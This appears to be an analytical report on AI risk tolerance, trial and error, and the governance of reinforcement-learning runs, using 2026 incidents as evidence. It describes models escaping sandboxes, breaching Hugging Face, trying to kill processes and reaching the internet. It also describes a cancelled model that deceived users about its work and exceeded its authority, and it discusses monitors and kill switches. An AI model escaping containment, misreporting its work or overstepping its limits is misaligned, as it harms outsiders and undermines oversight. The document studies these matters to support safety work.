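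People who disagree about the overall danger therefore agree that nobody has tested the most important case. Yudkowsky (2016) had already written to Christiano that they might be unable to test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". Experiments since then have shown that some of the predicted misbehaviour occurs and that some remedies work, but only in systems that people can still switch off and retrain.

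### Failures that people notice too late

Trial and error can also fail without a sudden leap in capability or deliberate deception. In one of Wentworth's examples, nobody thinks to check whether a fusion generator could be used as a bomb. Asking an AI adviser what to check may not be enough, as another of his examples shows.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder, which he has never seen before. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another says that the process is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord does not know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and listening to them argue does not help. He could make the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he does not understand, possibly from an adviser who wants to harm him. The advice is useful only if he already has a reason to trust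 the adviser, and finding such a reason is the original problem.

Consulting human experts raises a similar difficulty. People who know little about software cannot easily tell a good engineer from a bad one, so they may not realise they have chosen the wrong person. Wentworth thinks some general methods can help people choose better experts, but only to a limited extent.

Testing can fail when feedback is slow, as Wentworth's example of leaded petrol shows. A laboratory test would not have revealed the harm, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and in effect the public became that test. If an AI system caused a harm that took ten years to appear, and developers released a new model every six months, they would release 20 models before the harm appeared, and all 20 might share the fault.

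Wentworth argues that the underlying cause of human extinction could be less obvious than the final disaster, so people might not notice it. Lead, for example, made people less intelligent and more aggressive. A stronger effect of this kind, spread over years, could leave people less able to recognise or deal with a later threat, though he does not present this as likely. People did eventually discover the harm from lead, so the example shows that slow feedback delays correction. That delay is critical if the damage is irreversible by the time anyone understands it.

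Other failures persist because people measure the wrong thing. In an example from Christiano that Wentworth quotes, a campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade a voter to support a candidate, because it can count votes. It cannot learn in the same way how to help him judge whether that candidate would create the society he wants. An AI system that police used to reduce reported crime might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. If many institutions came to rely on such measures, people could lose control gradually, without seeing a distinct failure that prompted them to stop.

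Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century abilities. This is a reason to be cautious about using past survival as evidence of safety, but the size of the danger still depends on what future systems can do.

### Risk over many steps

Succeeding at the first critical try would not end the danger, because developers might go on to build more powerful systems. The earlier calculation for rare harm over many attempts also works for n steps that each have an independent chance p of unrecoverable failure:

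chance of no unrecoverable failure = (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 steps carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of completing them all safely is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The chance of disaster along the way is therefore 39.5%.

| Risk at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

To have a 99% chance of getting through all 50 steps, developers would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 1 in 5,000. For comparison, Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A 5–8% risk spread evenly over 50 steps would be 0.10–0.17% per step.

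Steps, like attempts, may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a training method always produces a fatal system and a 99% chance that it never does. The first step has a 1% risk, but if it succeeds, the method is safe and the remaining steps carry no risk, so the chance of getting through all 50 steps is 99%. In a less extreme case, the method is equally likely to carry no risk or a 2% risk at every step. The risk at the first step is again 1%, but the chance of getting through all 50 is 68%.

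These examples assume that the same method is equally safe for every system. If lessons carry over from one system to the next, developers may be able to reduce the risk as they go. If they do not, the risk may grow as systems become more powerful. Starting from a 1% risk at the first step, the results over 50 steps differ greatly:

| How the risk changes after each step | Chance of no unrecoverable failure |
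|---|---|
| It falls by half | 98% |
| It stays the same | 60.5% |
| It grows by 5% of its current value | 12% |

Taking fewer steps would not necessarily help, because each would be larger and would take developers further from systems they had already tested.

Developers could learn little from a clean record about which row of the table applied. Even if the risk were constant, 50 steps without a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 5.8% per step. Developers would need much better evidence before relying on the risk being as low as 1% per step. It would have to come from recoverable failures, experiments on weaker systems and an understanding of why the results should still apply.

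## How much failure during development is acceptable

AI developers can repair the damage from most failures during development and try again, so they have to decide how many failures to accept. They could not use reinforcement learning without accepting some, but if they set no limit, outsiders would be harmed by the failures developers learn from. Political scientists debated the same choice for nuclear power and industrial chemicals in the 1970s and 1980s.

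### Trial without error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means preventing harm, and resilience means being able to recover from harm that nobody foresaw. He argued that trial and error builds resilience, because people who face small dangers learn how to cope with larger ones. He objected to "trial without error", a rule that permits a new activity only after somebody has shown that it will do no harm.

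Wildavsky had already made this case in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that people learn by discovering their mistakes, so anyone who may act only when they know the outcome can never do anything new. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because users find the faults. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed a test of trial without error. Proving that something will do no harm is also very expensive, since investigators have to rule out one hypothetical danger after another, and this leaves less money for recovering from dangers they did not foresee.

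In the letter, Wildavsky recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occur. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply, because a country with several sources of energy copes better when one fails. The same reasoning counts against running most of the world's software agents on a few models that could share a fault.

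In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review that covers Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Saunders and colleagues met both conditions in their Atari experiments because they chose the catastrophes themselves and knew which safe action to substitute. OpenAI lacked this foreknowledge when its long-running model broke out of its sandbox.

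The political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued against nuclear power in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), thought people should rely on trial and error only if errors will be small, noticed soon, and correctable. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Morone and Woodhouse found similar limits in environmental policy. Some trials expose the whole planet to a mistake. Contaminated groundwater can take centuries to recover, and persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. They added that there may be too many possible errors to monitor, a difficulty Goodin's conditions leave out. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals at the time.

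Wildavsky objected to conditions like Goodin's because nobody can be sure beforehand how large an error will be. If people must be sure of this before the first trial, they are back to trial without error. This is a good answer to a demand for certainty, but it is weaker against a demand for evidence that errors will be small. A developer cannot guarantee that a coding agent will make only small mistakes, but it can make large ones much less likely by running the agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Goodin's conditions are therefore useful for designing a trial, even when nobody can say whether a whole technology meets them.

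### What the historical record supports

Wildavsky pointed out that society had become safer even as new hazards kept appearing, and concluded that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that much of the improvement came from scientists discovering hazards and governments monitoring public health. He also thought Wildavsky undervalued basic science, because people without a theory often cannot tell what a failure means.

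Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the greenhouse effect and threats to the ozone layer. They expected to find that regulators had done badly, but found no catastrophe and a fairly sensible set of strategies. Regulators tried to limit the damage from the worst accidents, often assumed the worst when they were uncertain, and tested for some dangers instead of waiting to learn about them from experience. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some harm might not have appeared yet. Their book dates from 1988, too early to show how the greenhouse effect turned out.

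They compared Three Mile Island with the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Staff at both plants made a long series of mistakes. At Three Mile Island, protective systems prevented serious effects on public health. At Bhopal, the storage tank's cooling unit was off, the equipment for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the spare tank was full. At least 2,000 people died. People could learn from the operators' errors at Three Mile Island without intolerable harm because engineers had anticipated an accident and installed protections. Anticipation therefore complements trial and error more than Wildavsky's contrast between them suggests.

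Organizations do not always learn from errors. Morone and Woodhouse report that a fault like the one that began the Three Mile Island accident had occurred several years earlier at another reactor, Davis-Besse. The regulator had received a report of it but apparently overlooked it among thousands of others. Nuclear companies also hesitated to propose safer designs, for fear that regulators would make them alter their existing reactors. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to collect and share incident reports. AI companies face a similar disincentive, since disclosing a failure risks stricter rules for their other models.

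### A decision rule

A developer can compare what a trial offers with what it may cost:

make the trial if B + V > H

B is the expected direct benefit, V is the expected value of the information gained from the trial, and H is the expected harm to everyone affected. Information has value here only if it could change a later decision.

Suppose a developer is considering widely releasing an agent that has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A sound agent would bring benefits worth 100 units, and a flawed one would do 1,000 units of net harm. Releasing the agent immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so the developer should hold it back unless further testing can show whether it is flawed.

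A small trial of the agent brings no direct benefit and does 10 units of harm if the agent is flawed, so its expected harm is 2. If the trial always exposes the flaw, the developer will release only a sound agent, and the expected value of the release decision, V, is 80. If the trial exposes a flaw with probability s, releasing the agent after a clean trial has an expected value of 80 − 200 × (1 − s). The developer will not release the agent if this value is negative, so V cannot fall below zero.

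| Chance that the trial exposes a flaw | Value of what it teaches | Value after subtracting expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 78 |
| 90% | 60 | 58 |
| 70% | 20 | 18 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 |

The trial with a 50% chance of exposing a flaw does little harm, but it is not worth running because finding no flaw would not justify a release.

A flaw that takes years to show makes a trial worse in two ways. It is less likely to appear before the developer has to decide, so V falls, and it does damage for longer, so H rises. If the delay raised the harm from a flawed agent to 100 units instead of 10, the expected harm would be 20 units, and a trial with a 70% chance of exposing the flaw would have no net value.

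When harm is irreversible, H includes everything that people can no longer do or have because of it. This matters most when the developer could wait. Suppose delaying a year to prepare does 3 units of harm and cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. If a failure does 100 units of harm, waiting prevents only 0.5 units on average and is not worth it, but if a failure does a million units, waiting prevents 5,000. V is also zero when a trial fails and leaves nobody to learn from it. But waiting is useful only if it reduces the risk, so Wildavsky's argument still applies to a delay during which nobody learns anything.

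A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm it causes gains from any trial whose total harm is less than ten times the company's benefit. Even a company that counts all the harm may impose it on people who get none of the benefit. People harmed by someone else's error are unlikely to find much comfort in a vague benefit to society. Wildavsky wanted decisions to depend on net benefit, and Short objected that this neglects fairness.

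Medical researchers deal with this by asking participants for informed consent, but van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that this can work for new technology. Often nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect, and the information those people would need may not exist yet. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one person block something that would greatly benefit the rest. He instead proposes collective approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with safeguards for individuals. People should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. The risks and benefits should be fairly shared, and those responsible should reverse any harm or compensate for it. Volunteers who test an unfinished product could have most of these protections, but Hugging Face could not refuse to take part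 in OpenAI's evaluation because it did not know about it.

Van de Poel also does not make approval depend on a calculated balance of risks and benefits, since people rarely know enough about an experimental technology to calculate one. He asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. The figures in the example above are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but the calculation is still useful for finding out which guess the decision depends on. In the example, it depends on how often the trial would expose a flaw, so the developer should put effort into finding that out.

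Another of his conditions improves the rule by requiring developers to use every other reasonable means of learning about a technology's risks before exposing society to it. A trial can pass the test B + V > H and still be a poor choice if developers could learn the same thing from a safer one.

### Economic models of learning about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, people learn more about the danger over time, and some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back.

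The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because progress also increases the possible damage. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly. Applying one rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough, since the same technology can be much more dangerous in one sector than in another.

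Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that faster adoption tends to be better if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use. Faster adoption exposes harms sooner, so regulators can respond to them. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible.

A calculation shows why the source of the learning matters so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes its first disaster at a rate of 0.2 per year. In one case, people discover the danger at that rate however much they use the technology, perhaps because researchers or other countries find it. In the other, the rate of discovery is proportional to use.

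| Years without a disaster | Chance of danger if time reveals it | Chance of danger if only use reveals it, at 10% of full use | Chance of danger if only use reveals it, with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 10% |

In the first case, society can learn a great deal while it waits. In the second, a ban teaches nobody anything, as Wildavsky warned.

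Researchers can study deliberately misaligned models without releasing them, but the failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in use, though a small group of employees was enough to reveal them. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 tasks, and a million more tasks would add almost nothing to the evidence that it exists. The need to learn from use is therefore a good reason for some use, but not for immediate mass use, unless the harm is very rare or arises only when many people use the system. Gans's argument also gives little support for moving quickly when the first harm might be impossible to recover from.

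In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model developers who are uncertain about the harm their algorithms may do to others. In their model, neither requiring a regulator's approval nor requiring tests produces the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, however, combining mandatory tests with liability for harm comes close to that outcome, even when there is a limit to how much a developer can pay.

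Liability alone can fail because a developer can't pay for more harm than its assets cover. A developer with assets of 50 units that causes 1,000 units of harm can pay for only 5% of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Testing can prevent the release of some of the most harmful systems, but this depends on tests being cheap and informative, and tests for dangerous AI capabilities are often neither.

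### Numerical tolerances in other industries

Some industries express the risk they will accept as a number. A one-in-a-million risk of death is small by everyday standards. Short cites estimates that smoking 1.4 cigarettes or travelling 1,000 miles by jet raises a person's chance of dying by about that much.

| Field | Tolerance | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large passenger aircraft | Less than 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each failure condition that would be catastrophic |
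| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Damage to the reactor core |
| UK workplaces | 1 in 1,000 per year | Upper limit on a worker's risk of death |
| UK public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Upper limit on the risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public |
| UK workers and public | 1 in a million per year | Level below which the regulator considers the risk broadly acceptable |

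The aviation figure comes from European and American guidance on aircraft design. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures in aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so they limited each condition to one accident per billion hours.

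The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage is one event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 100 reactors would together have about one event a century. Core damage does not always harm the public, as the Three Mile Island accident showed. The commission's broader goal, set in 1986, is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face.

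The British figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator. Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, a company has to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator also suggests a separate limit for large accidents. The chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be below 1 in 5,000 per year.

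### The rule of three

A developer that adopted a numerical tolerance would need evidence that it had met it. If each attempt independently has probability p of failing, the chance that n attempts all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough clean attempts that such a record would occur no more than 5% of the time at that rate:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

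Under the statistical rule of three, a developer needs about three million independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If some attempts fail, the developer needs more.

| Failures observed | Attempts needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
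| 3 | 7.8 million |

Three million attempts at similar tasks may amount to far fewer independent ones. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 tasks, 3,000 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the task. The developer then has only 1,000 independent cases, and if the model never fails, the tests show only that failures affect fewer than about 0.3% of tasks. This estimate applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.

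The rule applies to a model that stays the same during the test. R1-Zero changed after every 512 attempts, so testing each version three million times would have taken almost 6,000 times as many attempts as the training. A developer can realistically use the rule for a finished model, but not for every intermediate version.

The same calculation applies to aircraft. To demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, manufacturers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. They rely instead on backups and on knowing how the parts work. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can verify each system's rate with 300,000 hours of operation without a failure.

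A developer could try something similar with a model and a monitor. If the model tries a harmful action once in 1,000 attempts and the monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million attempts, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support each 1-in-1,000 rate separately. But RL can make the failures dependent, as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner.

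### Setting tolerances for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies do not seem to use risk thresholds for high-stakes decisions. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. The companies have instead used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Two models with the same capability can carry very different risks if one runs in a sealed laboratory and the other is available to everyone.

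Companies could compare an estimate of risk directly with the threshold, or use the threshold to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the second for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for deciding whether a particular model is acceptable. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody uses a model to carry out a certain kind of attack. Suppose also that experts think ten groups a year would try, and that a model with the relevant capability would give each a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, the chance of a successful attack is about 10% per year. To stay within the accepted limit, safeguards would have to prevent 99.9% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If experts thought 100 groups would try,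 that figure would rise to about 99.99%. These percentages are only as reliable as the estimate of how many groups would try, which is one reason to use them to set safeguards in advance, with a margin, and not to approve a model that barely passes.

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach. A company first sets a risk tolerance, then converts it into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and one for the strength of the safeguards. If the model reaches the first, the safeguards have to meet the second. Outsiders can check both, even if they disagree about the risk estimate behind them.

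A developer also has to convert a yearly tolerance into a rate per attempt. To meet the British suggestion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, an AI company making ten million attempts a year would have to keep the chance of such an accident below 1 in 50 billion per attempt. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 150 billion attempts without such an accident. No test could be that long, so a developer held to such a tolerance would have to rely on limiting what the agent can affect. The British regulator designed its figure for industrial sites, and nobody has adopted it for AI training.

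Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators should make sure there was some protection against every major type of catastrophe before arguing over exactly how safe is safe enough, which they saw as fine-tuning. Before the 1970s, American law made no special provision for toxic waste, while nuclear reactors received intense scrutiny. An AI company could make the same mistake if it set a precise tolerance for biological weapons but did not monitor what its agents did during training.

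### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment as a way to learn about safety. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it now expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems rather than expecting a single leap, as it once had. So it argued that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, and that releasing systems in stages would also give society time to adapt. OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to its earlier view.

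Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on GPT-2's release, accused the company of rewriting the history of that release. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions over nine months and shared what it learned at each stage, which he considered an early example of iterative deployment. He also feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company held a system back. He thought this attitude very dangerous for advanced AI.

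The fact that GPT-2 did little harm does not show that OpenAI's caution was a mistake. OpenAI had to decide before it knew how harmful the model would be, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice for information that could have changed the decision. The decision rule supports Brundage here, since it favors neither release nor delay by default. A developer that wants to release a system needs evidence that a failure would be tolerable, and anyone who wants to delay it needs a reason to expect that waiting will help.

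The events of 2026 gave both sides evidence. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model led to new tests and safeguards, the kind of learning the company had promised.

Some of the other lessons came from incidents that harmed outsiders. The Hugging Face breach occurred in an evaluation, so it is not direct evidence against staged release, but it still harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in the trial. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm the year's incidents caused outsiders, or how much the resulting improvements prevented, so we don't know which was greater.

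Goodin's conditions give a mixed result for these incidents. The known damage was recoverable, which is consistent with small errors. But when OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems, detection was slow and the first repair was incomplete.

OpenAI could probably have learned some of the same things more safely. A developer needs a long task and a barrier to discover that a model will try to escape during the task, but it does not need a live internet connection on the other side of the barrier. A second barrier with only simulated websites behind it would have revealed much the same behaviour and made harm to outsiders far less likely. This setup would have taught OpenAI less about how real organisations detect and respond to an intrusion, but the company could have studied that with organisations that agreed to take part.

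## Rules for starting, stopping and resuming a training run

After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI needed rules for unreleased models. Its *Preparedness Framework* dealt mainly with deployment, except for models at the Critical level. In September 2026, the company proposed requiring permission for every large reinforcement learning run to continue.

### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

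The guidelines of 28 September would let a frontier RL run continue only with structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify its practices, so the September guidelines describe good practice more than they set binding rules.

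Many of the technical guidelines respond to faults that earlier runs exposed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that agents and people clean up the training data and that graders penalise attempts to exploit an environment. It also says graders should not see a model's reasoning. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that would block the model from going further. They should test their own sandboxes by attacking them with checkpoints from frontier runs, but only after analysing whether this is safe. They should also attack every service a model could access in training, such as a stored copy of web pages. Records of what agents did should go into write-once storage so that nobody can edit them later.

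Zvi Mowshowitz's operational guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* include dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people assume that a project has failed and explain how it happened. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist give approval. If all three have to agree, any one of them can stop a run. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to block a run is not limited to one level of management.

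OpenAI also recommends an alert that pages a person on call and can pause the affected run automatically, even if nobody answers. In August, its rule had been that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

Automatic pauses can delay a run considerably. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning they miss few real problems, but such monitors usually raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one attempt in 100,000. A run the size of R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million attempts, would set off about 53 false alarms. If each stopped the whole run for half an hour, the run would lose a little over a day. At one false alarm per 1,000 attempts, it would lose 110 days, and the developer would be under strong pressure to make the monitor less sensitive. Pausing only the flagged job would reduce the delay, but it would leave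 other agents running that might be part of the same attack.

After an incident, developers are supposed to find the root cause, examine how they detected it, write a postmortem and publish the results.

The guidelines cover only RL training, not pretraining, internal deployment or release. Mowshowitz's main complaint is about what counts as an incident. He wants OpenAI to count one as soon as a model intends or attempts something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Under this definition, for example, OpenAI would probably have given a higher severity rating to the incident in which its long-running model tried to kill every process it could.

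### Whether a safety case adds anything

A safety case can be a real argument or just a completed form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed with those in industries that have used them since the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. In those industries, engineers start the case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. Most of the proposed AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to deploy.

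Aircraft engine manufacturers test their engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but the tests are only one part of the case that an engine is safe. The engine is safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a successful test flight could not replace those decisions. An AI developer that trains a model, looks for faults and finds none has only test results as evidence that the model is safe.

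OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by calling for evidence about data, graders and containment while the developer can still change them. An argument based on this evidence can support claims that tests cannot, such as that a model was never rewarded for a particular exploit because engineers had removed it from the environment.

But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument by stage, as in one proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A case for the RL run alone has this weakness. Even if its authors showed correctly that the sandbox would hold during training, the case would be misleading about the model if they hadn't also asked whether the run would teach it habits that become dangerous once employees connect it to their files.

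Feakins and colleagues call the worst outcome "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision already made. They also criticise how some AI safety cases are constructed. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. For example, a model's failure on 50 hacking problems supports the claim only if the problems resemble real attacks and the model performed as well as it could. A reviewer can challenge those assumptions if the author has written them down.

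Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases for AI in general have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. Both sides would therefore reject a document written to justify a run that is going ahead anyway. A simple test for paper safety is whether any run has failed its review. OpenAI could publish how many cases its reviewers rejected or sent back, and this would not reveal commercial secrets.

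### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal deployment and one before external deployment. The reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gets wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. These reviews fill the gap that the September guidelines left after training. They could answer the objection to separate arguments if each reviewer has to read the previous stage's case.

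OpenAI had already tied safety cases to its research software through Control Room, a system announced that month and described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with every request for model output. The program that runs the model checks the number before responding. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system cancels the number, and the model produces nothing more for that job. If Control Room fails, all such requests are refused.

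This design doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue after the model stops, so a program already running might still do damage. It also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

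The 35 seconds is the longest delay between an instruction to stop and the end of the model's output. Detection takes much longer. In the September breach, the agent could have had up to 18 minutes before a person began to review the alert. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but faster detection would save more time. An automatic stop would also remove the wait for a person. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes one that halts the work when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

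### Who approves the run

OpenAI's own staff write the safety cases, review them and decide what happens next. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. A board committee oversees these decisions. The November post allows even more discretion, because the group "may" review decisions about a model's readiness.

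The people who approve a run know more about it than any outsider, but they work for a company that loses money and research time whenever they refuse. That incentive gives outsiders a reason to want evidence beyond the approvers' assurances, though it doesn't mean the approvers will allow unsafe runs. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found suggest that outside reviewers can contribute even when insiders are checking carefully.

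One useful protection is to state in advance what would make an approval invalid. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to justify in writing its acceptance of a model's risks and to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. A reviewer who approved a run because its sandbox had no route to the internet would then have to reopen the decision if somebody found one.

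The four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November will examine some of this evidence. METR will make two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

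Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo is allowed to explain how the removal affects its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

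Four months is also far longer than most of the pauses in 2026. An outside assessment can be a condition for resuming after a short pause only if the assessors are already inside the company and know its systems.

### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output for research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and then checked the other jobs one by one, and longer pauses followed.

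| OpenAI pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL training, summer | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and widened monitoring |
| Largest planned RL run | The same | One run | Until 28 August | Used smaller runs to study behaviour and check safeguards |
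| 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Added safeguards and barred internet access in frontier training |

The restart date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. According to OpenAI's August post, many jobs involving Astra stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended, until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research going first. Resuming job by job let OpenAI keep the riskiest work on hold while restarting the research it needed to make that work safer.

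OpenAI made its network controls stricter over the summer, but they still failed to contain a model that found a faulty setting in September. However, the expanded monitoring limited the error to minutes instead of days. This breach supports OpenAI's decision to require several safeguards. It also suggests that finishing a list of security work does not prove a run can safely resume.

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases during the September pause, three days before training resumed. Singh reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, a day after METR and Redwood Research described new vulnerabilities in its systems. The public could not have judged the conditions for resuming at the time, and those conditions evidently did not include publishing the outside review.

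That summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It separately delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic described this decision as independent of any security incident. The delay therefore shows that a leading company was willing to wait, but it is not a test of a rule that ties pauses to incidents.

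These pauses were short compared with the pace of the field. If a rival's capabilities kept doubling every four months, they would grow by about 6% during an 11-day pause, 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks. A company may accept the two shorter pauses fairly easily. A pause of four months, which a serious alignment problem might require, would let the rival double its capabilities.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

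In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since cited this as an example of holding back a model to meet its safety standards. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive and more prone to exceeding its authority. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

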